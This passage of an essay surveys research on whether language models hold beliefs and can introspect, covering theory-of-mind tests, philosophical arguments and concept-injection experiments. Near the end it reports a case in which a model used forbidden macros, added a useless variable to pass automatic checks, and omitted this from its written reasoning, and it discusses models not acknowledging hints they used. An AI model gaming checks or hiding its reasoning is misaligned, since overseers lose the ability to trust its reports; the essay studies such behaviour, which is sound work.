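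The psychologist Tomer Ullman described one such failure in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). In the story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, correctly predicted that someone who had read only the label would expect chocolate. It made the same prediction when Ullman added that the bag was transparent. The model seems to have matched the story to a familiar kind without working out what the person could see. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so its mistake is weak evidence about current models, but the mistake is still a good reason to vary the stories.

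Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang reported in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) that they could read from a model's activations both whether a statement was actually true and whether it was true from a character's point of view. When they altered these activations, the model's answers about what characters believed changed greatly. This is much closer to the single inner state that Whiten wanted to test for in chimpanzees. Povinelli could still ask whether the state represents a belief or only which events the character was present for, because in a story these usually go together.

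Sohail and colleagues tested models with games, in which knowing the usual answer to a story doesn't help. In one game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Each model played the employee for 150 rounds against a program that adapted to its choices. GPT-5 did about as well as human players. Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 did much worse, but improved when the researchers had them predict the employer's choice in each round before making their own.

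The predictions were often poor. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance, DeepSeek did no better than chance, and Gemini did worse. Yet Gemini's average score rose from 14.2 to 22.4 points a round, so a higher score is weak evidence that a model understood its opponent. Stronger evidence came from a version of rock-paper-scissors in which some opponents reasoned further ahead than others. GPT-5 adjusted how far ahead it reasoned to suit each opponent and got better results than the human players.

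In both games the opponent was a simple program, although the researchers told the human players it was a person. GPT-5 could have done well by learning how the opponent's moves depended on earlier ones, without attributing beliefs to it. Povinelli's objection applies here too, and equally to the human players. The games show that some models can predict an adaptive opponent, but the evidence that models distinguish what someone believes from what is true comes mainly from tests using stories and studies of the models' activations.

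### Arguments for explaining the behaviour away

Grzankowski and colleagues examine two kinds of argument for discounting such evidence. According to the robustness argument, if a model passes some tests of an ability but fails others that the ability should be enough to pass, the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes. Similarly, if a student does well on one teacher's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's, the teacher should suspect that the student memorised the answers or cheated.

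They reply that people who have an ability also sometimes fail to show it, as with the question about Moses and the ark. In another experiment, people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", and many later remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list, but nobody concludes from this that people have no memories. Some of the false statements that models produce may have a similar cause, since they fit the subject.

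Whether a failure counts against belief also depends on what belief requires. People usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against what they believe. If belief requires this discomfort, a model without it has no beliefs, however well it reasons. If making simple assertions is enough, even a very simple chatbot has beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a bad enough pattern of errors would be strong evidence that a model lacked an ability, so their reply counters only conclusions drawn from isolated mistakes.

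The etiological argument denies that language models have beliefs because of how developers trained them or how they work. In one version, beliefs are superfluous because multiplying large tables of numbers already explains every answer. Grzankowski and colleagues hold that this version succeeds only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. Neurons explain everything people do in much the same sense, yet most philosophers don't think this rules out beliefs. Anyone who uses the argument against models has to apply it to people too or explain the difference.

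In the other version, the critic argues that something about models rules out a mental state altogether. For example, a critic may argue that a model can't feel pain because pain requires a body. Models don't have bodies, but people dispute whether pain or any other mental state requires one, so the critic has to defend that requirement first.

These replies work well against general descriptions such as "it just multiplies numbers", but less well against a specific account of how a model reached a particular answer. If researchers traced GPT-3.5's answer about the popcorn to the word "chocolate" alone, that would explain the answer better than the claim that the model had worked out what the person believed. Refuting both arguments also adds no evidence that models have beliefs.

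Many critics also think that people see minds too readily. Freire and colleagues made that case with their idea of linguistic pareidolia. Grzankowski and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from people's readiness to attribute beliefs to models. They treat it as evidence about what words like "belief" mean, though other findings can outweigh it. Biologists likewise start from what people ordinarily call plants, even if they later decide that kelp isn't one. This is a fair point about the word, but it is weak evidence about any particular model because, as Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge, people also attributed understanding to ELIZA.

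They end up defending a cautious view. Some accounts of belief require fairly little, such as Fodor's, which asks for an inner state with a content and the right effects. A model that met these conditions would have what they call "F-beliefs", even if human belief involves more. They expect consciousness to require much more. An obvious objection is that anyone can make a model a believer by choosing an easy definition. They answer that F-belief is a real kind of mental state, not an arbitrary definition. That may be so, but they assert it more than they prove it, and their strongest critics would deny it.

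### Simulating a mind and having one

The philosopher Tim Crane is one such critic. In *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?* (2026), he distinguishes a simulation of a mind from a replica of one. He also objects to arguing that a computer could be sentient on the basis of computational functionalism, the view that having a mind consists in running the right computations. He thinks this argument begs the question because it assumes that computation is enough for a mind.

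Crane's article is about sentience, but he has made a similar point about understanding. The New Statesman (2024) quotes him on the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man in a room who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering written Chinese questions. His answers seem fluent, but he understands none of them, and Searle concluded that a computer following such rules would not understand Chinese either. Crane agrees that computation alone is not enough for understanding, but adds that the conclusion is less obvious if the room has legs, a nose, hands and ears.

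Whether the distinction between simulating something and doing it applies to thought depends on what kind of thing thinking is. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a computer that simulates an adding machine really does add, because adding just means getting from the numbers to their sum in the right way. A good enough simulation of reasoning would be reasoning if reasoning is like addition, but even a perfect simulation might contain no reasoning if it is like a storm. Pain seems more like the storm, and working out which way to turn in a maze seems more like addition.

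Crane would probably say that this comparison also assumes computational functionalism, but a dispositionalist can make it without that assumption. For a dispositionalist, belief is a pattern in how something acts and reacts, whatever produces it. Crane's charge is strongest against people who assume that thought is computation and then conclude that computers think. Someone who assumes that thought must be more than computation, and concludes that computers don't think, would be making the same mistake.

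Another of Crane's reasons for doubt is that a mind must have something like a single point of view, as Arnold (2026) summarizes his argument in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Crane. A model answering hundreds of thousands of people at once seems to have many. One could reply that each instance has its own point of view, since Smolin and Wilder found that instances of the same model could reach different estimates. But an instance may last only a few minutes, and Crane is thinking of an organism with one consciousness. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, denies that thinking mostly depends on consciousness of that kind. Hurlburt's sampling can't settle this, because it covers only thoughts that people were aware of.

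### Fair comparisons, and people who compare themselves to models

Critics often list things that models do badly and people supposedly do well. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) argues that many such comparisons involve anthropofabulation, an exaggerated view of human performance that he had also found in research on animals. He discusses deep neural networks, which include language models, but not their use of language.

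One complaint is that networks need millions of examples while a child can learn from one. In an earlier draft, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, Buckner replies that this undercounts the child's examples. An infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from thousands of angles, and the brain may replay those experiences during sleep. He thinks it might be fair to count this as tens of thousands of examples. Another complaint is that nobody can tell why a network made a decision. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers never mentioned position when they explained their choice of stockings, which suggests that people's decisions can be obscure too.

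Smolin and Wilder point out that people, like language models, contradict themselves when someone rewords a question, and that people's beliefs do not obey the rules of probability. It would be unfair to deny that a model has beliefs because of inconsistencies that people also show. But some differences remain even in a fair comparison. For example, Millière and Buckner note that language models see vastly more words in training than any child hears.

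Judging models by a human standard can also make a conclusion look more secure than it is. A commentary in *Nature* credited language models with general intelligence on the ground that people don't have to be perfect to count as intelligent. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) criticises the commentary for relying on functionalism. Buckner's argument helps against critics who point to a model's failures, but it doesn't answer Salvaggio's objection. Crane, for example, could accept that a model does everything as well as a person and still deny that it thinks.

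People can take too low a view of human thinking. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) gives that name to the biased belief that human thought works like a large language model. Hearing a model talk like a person may lead people to infer that their own thinking works the same way. Words such as "hallucination" and "training data" also give them a vocabulary for describing themselves in these terms. Capraro accepts that people predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, but argues that similar sentences need not come from similar processes. LLMorphism could lead teachers, for example, to treat a fluent answer as all there is to understanding.

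Capraro's paper is conceptual and says that there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what it does. Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* raises a similar worry, warning that if we confuse ourselves with our machines, we "also underestimate ourselves". Buckner's argument does not require this confusion, because people could think less well than they suppose, as he claims, and still think quite differently from a language model.

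Fluent language models also do little to weaken the evidence that other people think, because that evidence includes their human brains and the ancestry they share with us, as well as what they say. A message from an unknown sender online is weaker evidence of human thought, because a model might have written it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

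The result is certain because Lean checks that each step follows from what came before. Lean does not check how Claude arrived at the result, and it would accept the same lines from a person, a model or a random generator that happened to produce them.

Several explanations that don't involve thought are much less likely given the proof. Claude can't have copied it, because nobody had a proof to copy, so the mimicry objection has little force here. Blind trial and error would almost never produce a correct proof of this length. Alpöge didn't do all the thinking either. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes him saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Millière and Buckner describe a more careful sceptic, who thinks that models succeed mainly on problems close to their training examples. Such a sceptic could say that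 each step resembled something in the mathematical literature, but human mathematicians also build on known methods, and the hard part was choosing and combining so many steps correctly.

Dennett counts a good enough chess program as a believer, and on his account the proof is strong evidence that Claude had beliefs about the mathematics. Someone who can't predict a strong chess program's moves can still predict that it will find a way to win. Similarly, someone who assumed that Claude wanted a proof and believed what it had already established could predict that it would abandon a line of argument after finding a counterexample. A follower of Dennett would want to check such predictions against the record of Claude's work, since the finished proof leaves out the abandoned attempts.

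A dispositionalist needs to know what Claude would do besides write the proof. Somebody who believes a lemma, a minor result used to prove a larger one, will use it in other problems and object to claims that contradict it. Researchers could remove one condition from a lemma in the proof and ask Claude what would go wrong. If Claude could say which later steps failed, and did so for many lemmas, it would have much of the pattern of dispositions that makes up belief. If it could write the proof but not answer such questions, it would be one of Schwitzgebel's in-between cases.

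For a representationalist, the proof makes it likely that something inside Claude carried information about the mathematics, because its choice of steps had to depend on what it had already proved. But the proof doesn't identify the internal states that carried this information or show that they have the content of a belief. To find out, researchers would have to locate a state that stands for a particular lemma, change that state and see whether Claude stopped relying on the lemma. Marks and Tegmark did something similar with simple statements about cities, which are far easier to isolate than a step in a long proof.

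It might also be hard to say what had the thoughts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent as a model plus a "harness", a program that calls the model repeatedly, runs its tools and keeps track of its work. A single instance is unlikely to have held all 17 million lines at once. If different instances proved different parts, each might have believed its own lemmas without any of them believing the whole argument. Large groups of human mathematicians have produced proofs this way too, and people don't usually doubt that the members of those groups were thinking.

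Crane's position is compatible with everything Claude did. A proof can be valid even if its producer did not understand it, so he could say that Claude produced a real proof by simulating a mathematician's reasoning. The philosopher Tom Cochrane would object for a different reason. In *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026), he holds that mental states require goals of one's own, which living things have because they must keep themselves alive, and that people set the goals that ultimately drive AI agents. A student who solves a problem because a teacher assigned it is still thinking, but Cochrane could reply that the student cares about something, if only passing. Neither objection depends on a weakness in the proof, so proving a harder theorem would not answer them.

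## What language models report about their own states

If asked how it came up with a step in a proof, Claude would answer fluently. But mathematicians have often described how their ideas came to them, and a model that had learned from their accounts could tell a convincing story of discovery whatever had happened inside it. People make up explanations too, as shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study did when explaining their choices. With a model, though, researchers can change an internal state and see whether the report changes with it.

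### What would make a report introspective

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) proposed conditions that a model's report must meet to count as introspective. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which first published the study in October 2025. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. A model's correct statement that it is a transformer, the design most language models share, does not meet the second condition, because the model learned to say this in training and would say it whatever its internal state.

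The state must also affect the report directly, not through text the model has already written. A model that has written three paragraphs about the sea could reread them and infer that it was representing the sea, but any other reader could infer the same. Carruthers thinks people learn about their own beliefs in much the same way, but Lindsey doesn't count this kind of inference as introspection in a model.

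Finally, the model must register the state as its own before reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because the stimulation makes that word more likely. The sentence would be true, but nothing in the model would have registered the thought before the word came out. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that any model meets this condition.

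A test doesn't show introspection if someone with no access to the model's internal states could guess the answers. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found this problem in an experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues. Those researchers had a model read sentences about everyday conduct, such as telling a baby you hate her, and sorted the sentences into two groups by the activations they produced. They then gave the model some labelled examples and asked it to sort new sentences. The model did well, but Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that did at least as well using only the model's initial numbers for the words, before any further processing. When they based the groups on an arbitrary pattern in the activations, unrelated to what the sentences meant, the model did little better than if it had always picked the more common group. So in the original experiment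 it may have been judging the sentences rather than its own activations.

Another approach is to compare a model with a well-informed outsider. van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. It did this better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. But the first model may have just worked out its response to each situation, as a woman can predict what she would order by reading the menu and choosing, without examining her mind. Siyuan Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's answers matched the probabilities it gave those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

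### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main experiment avoids guessing by putting something into the model that does not appear in the text. For the concept of bread, it works like this:

1. Record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and do the same for many other words.
2. Subtract the average for the other words from the recording for "bread". What remains is the pattern for bread.
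3. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and that they will do so on some trials.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On some trials, add the pattern for bread to one layer's activations while the model reads the question and answers. On the others, add nothing.
5. Count a success only if the answer makes sense, says yes, names the right concept and reports noticing something before mentioning the concept.

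Lindsey used a second language model to grade the answers. The last requirement excludes answers like one from Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, after he injected "amphitheaters" in a late layer. The model reported detecting nothing, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd and then reported an injected thought. It had caught a slip in its own output, which a listener could also have caught.

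The question also has two parts, first whether there is a thought and then what it is. The pattern for bread may well make a model more likely to output "bread", but there is no obvious reason it would make "yes" more likely.

Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials across 50 concepts at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never reported an injected thought, nor did the other publicly released Claude models. To check that the injections did not simply make Opus 4.1 agreeable, Lindsey repeated them with unrelated questions that it normally answered no to, and it did not say yes more often.

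A yes from Opus 4.1 is therefore much more informative than a no. A hundred trials without a false alarm are compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Even at that rate, if the chance of an injection was 50% beforehand, a yes should raise it to about 87%, while a no should lower it only to about 45%.

Weak injections often went unnoticed. Strong ones could overwhelm the model. After an injection of "vegetables", for example, it said that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Sometimes the concept affected the answer while the model denied noticing anything. In one case, it said that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm. Opus 4.1 also needed to know what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 answers suggested that it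 had detected the concept.

Successful answers often included details that no one could check. After an injection of "constellations", Opus 4.1 said that Orion and the Big Dipper were appearing vividly in its processing. The experiment supports the claim that the model noticed something related to constellations. The mimicry objection applies to the rest of its answer.

Lindsey also ran a test similar to the switched-photograph trick. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 called it an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for bread into the activations from before the reply, the model accepted the word as its own. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have been using those earlier activations to judge what it had intended. That judgment is better grounded than the explanations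 people gave for photographs they had rejected, but someone with access to the activations can give a model a false belief about its own intention.

Lindsey also told models to write a particular sentence while either thinking or not thinking about aquariums. The pattern for aquariums was present after both instructions, so mentioning aquariums had some effect. The pattern was stronger when the models were told to think about them, so the instruction had a further effect. Nachev and Husain had asked for the same comparison in the case of the patient who imagined tennis.

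### Noticing a change and naming it

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, looked for the cause of these reports in models whose weights are public. Working mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B and 500 concepts, they found a group of internal features, which they called gates, that make the model answer no by default. An injection activates a very large number of other features, and each weakens the gates slightly. If their combined effect is large enough, the model can say yes.

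To test this account, Macar and colleagues injected concepts but held the gates at the values they have when nothing is injected. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When the researchers began the model's answer with the statement that it had detected a thought, it still named the right concept 46.2% of the time, down from 57.7%. So noticing an injection and naming its content depend on largely separate processes.

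The models' ability to tell trials with an injection from trials without one depended heavily on training. Before developers trained Gemma to act as an assistant, it reported detecting a thought on 42.3% of trials with no injection, about as often as on trials with one. Another model, OLMo, has public versions from each stage of training. It began to distinguish the two kinds of trial only after its developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

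Training also seems to have made Gemma too reluctant to report injected concepts. Macar and colleagues removed a pattern in its activations that leads it to refuse requests. At a lower injection strength than before, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. They suspect the model had learned to deny having thoughts, which hid an existing ability to detect the concepts. Adding a trained pattern to its activations raised detection by about 75 percentage points, even for concepts left out of the training, and caused no false alarms. Such models can therefore probably do better than the 20% Lindsey found.

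In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They too found that models detected injections much more often than they correctly named the injected concepts.

| Model | Noticed the injection | Noticed it and named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | at least 20% | about 20% | 0 of 100 trials |
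| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal pattern removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, best layer for each measure | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 trials |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer for each measure | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 trials |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the teams used different injection strengths and the figures for Qwen and Llama leave out incoherent answers. Thirty trials without a false alarm are also compatible with an underlying false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

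Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Both models tended to choose common, concrete and pleasant words whatever concept was injected. If they had partly detected the concept, their wrong guesses should have been close to it, such as "cake" for "bread".

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. When the models do name the right concept, they may do so only because the injected pattern makes them more likely to talk about it. When the injection was stopped just before Qwen began its answer, Qwen noticed it about as often, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses came early, about 12 words into an answer, while right ones could take more than 40. Lederman and Mahowald liken this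 to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice that something has affected them and then make up what it was.

A model can also report where a change occurred. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller models a text with ten marked words, injected a concept at one of the words or at none, and asked which it was. They took each answer from the probabilities the model gave the permitted replies, so they didn't need a second model to grade it. The three models named the right word 54%, 44% and 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They correctly answered "none" on 89%, 63% and 88% of the trials without an injection. These scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. As with noticing and naming, separate parts of each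 model influenced whether it reported a change and where it located the change.

*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that locating a change may not take much. The researchers altered one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3 32B and asked the model which it was. A version not yet trained as an assistant was right 89.6% of the time. Macar and colleagues found that models without this training could not tell an injection from no injection, but the two results may be compatible, because Rubin and colleagues asked only which sentence had changed, not whether one had. A model could contain information about a change's location and still have no settled threshold for saying that nothing happened.

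That information is easy to find. Before OLMo had received any training, when its weights were still random, a simple classifier using its activations could identify the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. A network with random weights has no knowledge of its own states. The injection leaves a trace in the network's later computations, and training may teach a model to turn that trace into an answer without giving it any broader knowledge of its own workings.

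### Looking inward or noticing something odd

Singh and colleagues accept that some models detect injections but doubt that the models recognize them as injections. In Lindsey's experiment, the only trials with anything unusual were those with an altered state, so a model that merely noticed something odd would have scored just as well.

They therefore added trials in which they didn't alter the activations but filled the prompt with sentences such as "You can't stop thinking about sushi" and "Everything revolves around sushi". Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had detected real injections with few false alarms, often reported injections on these trials too. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 48.5% of these trials, but on only 10.9% of the trials with a real injection.

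The models also did badly when Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B attributed 40.2% of real injections to an injection and 37.6% to the prompt. It reported an injection less often (17.3%) when only the prompt was odd, so it may have had some ability to tell the two apart, but it was wrong much more often than it was right.

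Two earlier results point the other way. Lindsey found that models could name a concept he had injected while they read a sentence and could also copy out the sentence correctly, so they had not mistaken the concept for part of the text. Lederman and Mahowald replaced a model's "Ok" early in the conversation with a stray word such as "Bread", and neither of their models falsely reported an injection. Models apparently don't mistake every oddity in the text for an injected thought. A long passage about being obsessed with sushi may be more likely to mislead a model, partly because it states what the model is thinking.

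Lederman and Mahowald found a different weakness. In the layers where Qwen detected injections best, they asked it whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands. At one setting, it answered yes 29% of the time. It answered yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often to the real question, so a tendency to agree doesn't fully explain its answers. At many other layers, though, it was just as likely to report that a different model had received an injection. A yes from a model under injection is therefore weak evidence unless researchers have also tested it with absurd questions.

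Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "introspection". Zou and colleagues hold that noticing an internal anomaly is introspection if the report meets Lindsey's conditions. Singh and colleagues use the word only where one state represents another as a state of the model. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large. Its output would be accurate and would depend on the state it described, but the rule would not represent anything about itself.

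Such a simple rule does not explain the results. When Zou and colleagues injected random patterns as large as the concepts, their models located them less often than chance. Lindsey found that random patterns had to be much larger before Opus 4.1 detected them at all, and even then it detected them in only nine of 100 trials. But a more complicated rule might explain the results, also without representing the state as the model's own.

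The same dispute arose over the monkeys that declined memory tests, and researchers looked for further evidence by letting monkeys bet on their answers. Singh and colleagues similarly say a model would give better evidence by using what it detected about its own processing, for example to hedge an answer. A researcher could inject a disruptive pattern while a model solves an arithmetic problem and see whether the model bets less on its answer, and whether it does so only when the disruption has made it less accurate. Success would not prove that the model was thinking about its own state, but it would show that the model could use the signal for more than answering a question about injections.

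### Models made to say that they are conscious

In these experiments, researchers could check a model's report against what they had injected. They have no such check when a model says that it is conscious. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, showed how easily such statements change. They found a pattern in the activations of three small models that made the models more likely to agree that they were conscious. Adding this pattern raised the models' average rating of their own consciousness from 2.31 to 7.17 out of 10. Removing the pattern that makes models refuse harmful requests raised the average to 4.61.

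Adding the consciousness pattern also changed the models' answers on many other subjects. They attributed far more mind to technological artefacts, whose rating rose from 1.88 to 6.82, and to natural things other than animals. Their average answer about belief in God rose from 4.58 to 5.01 on a six-point scale, and their answers about life after death shifted from doubt to leaning towards belief. Their ratings of human minds hardly changed, and they did no worse on tests of reasoning about what people believe.

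Kim and colleagues leave open whether any model is conscious. The models rated their own minds almost exactly as they rated chatbots in general, both before and after the change. This suggests that they were applying to themselves a general opinion about what has a mind, rather than basing their ratings on some inner condition.

Adding the pattern may have let the models honestly report an opinion they already held. But hardly anyone would treat their stronger belief in God as evidence about God, and there is no better reason to treat their higher ratings as evidence that they are conscious. J. L. Austin held that we may believe what people say about their own minds unless we have a particular reason not to, as we do here.

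Models' denials of consciousness are no more reliable than their claims to have it. A model that rates its consciousness at 2.31 was trained in a way that discourages claims of consciousness, so its low rating reflects that training. The same is true when a model says it has no thoughts. Gemma seems to have learned to deny having thoughts, and this habit made it miss changes it could otherwise have reported.

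In one experiment, removing the refusal pattern made Gemma's reports about its own states more accurate. In the other, it made models more likely to say they were conscious, and nobody can tell whether that made their reports more or less accurate. Researchers who use any method to get models to speak more freely about themselves therefore have to show that it improves accuracy on questions with known answers before anyone relies on it for questions without them.

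### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that looks like a transcript of thinking. Researchers can test whether this text mentions what influenced the answer. They put a hint in the question, compare the answers with those the model gives without it, and check whether the reasoning mentions using the hint. van Duijn and colleagues report in an October 2026 survey that in such tests by Yanda Chen and colleagues, models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of cases. In earlier work by Miles Turpin and colleagues, the correct option came first in every worked example, and models followed the pattern by favouring the first option in their own answers.

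The written reasoning is still useful, because a model that leaves out the hint may still depend on the steps it writes down. Claude Opus 4.7 did so when a correct text grid helped it with the mazes. A reader can often learn from the reasoning how a model reached its answer, but cannot conclude that nothing else influenced the answer.

A model's written reasoning can leave out something important. *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, by akulakov, recounts a case from Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. The model used macros in a script where it was not supposed to, and added a variable, "No_macro_used=True", that had no function in the program. Its written reasoning did not mention any wish to deceive, but a tool that translates activations into words produced a description of a trick to get past automatic checks. That description is an interpretation, but it fits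 the script, where the useless variable is hard to explain any other way.

Models do better when they have a definite process to describe. Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues trained two OpenAI models to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each buying something different, such as a flat or a refrigerator. The researchers gave each person random weights for five features of the options. They showed the models thousands of that person's choices, but never the weights, and then asked how much each feature counted.

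The models' answers had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that governed their choices, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Models without this training could not guess the weights from common sense about what people want. Practice at accurate reporting raised the correlations to about 0.75 for kinds of choice that the practice had not covered. Plunkett and colleagues allow that the training may have stored facts about the models' preferences, which the models could then recall without observing a decision as they made it. But the reports were partly right about the causes of the models' choices, and causes are what people report least accurately about themselves. Morris's earlier study also found that people gave fairly accurate accounts of their choices when the options had definite features to weigh.

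### Scoring reports by models and by people

Researchers can change a model's state while keeping the text exactly the same, and repeat the trial hundreds of times with a model that remembers nothing of the last one. They can also trace some of the steps between the state and the report, as Macar and colleagues did with the gates. Nobody can add the pattern for bread to a shopper's brain and ask whether she notices. Johansson and Hall could switch a photograph, but not directly change the preference that had led someone to choose it. In these respects, the evidence about a model's self-reports is already better than the evidence about most human ones.

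Injecting patterns into a model has its own weakness, because researchers have to infer what a pattern means. "Bread" is their name for the difference between one set of recordings and the average of others, and that difference might also include something about food or common words. The label has some support, because injecting the pattern strongly enough makes a model talk about bread. But Lindsey also injected concept patterns in reverse, and Opus 4.1 detected these about as often as the ordinary ones. It named such things as mirrors, water and Pennsylvania. Nobody knows what the reverse of bread means, if it means anything, so nobody can mark these answers right or wrong. Brain decoders have a similar problem, but a person in a scanner can at least confirm that she was imagining what she was told to imagine.

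Like the place that a rat's cells represent, the concept of bread is neither true nor false, so it is not a thought in the full sense either. A model that correctly reports an injected thought about bread makes a true statement about itself, but it reports a concept rather than a belief. The experiments therefore do not show how well models report their beliefs.

Language models may find it easier to report what they believe than how they arrived at an idea. If Claude is asked whether it believes a certain lemma, it can answer by considering the lemma, without introspecting. If it then relies on the lemma in its work, its report was right. Smolin and Wilder's results fit this, since the probabilities that the strongest models stated were good guides to their decisions. But considering the lemma won't tell Claude how it found it. Without a record of its attempts, Claude would have to reconstruct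 what happened, and it might draw on the many stories it has read about how mathematicians have ideas.
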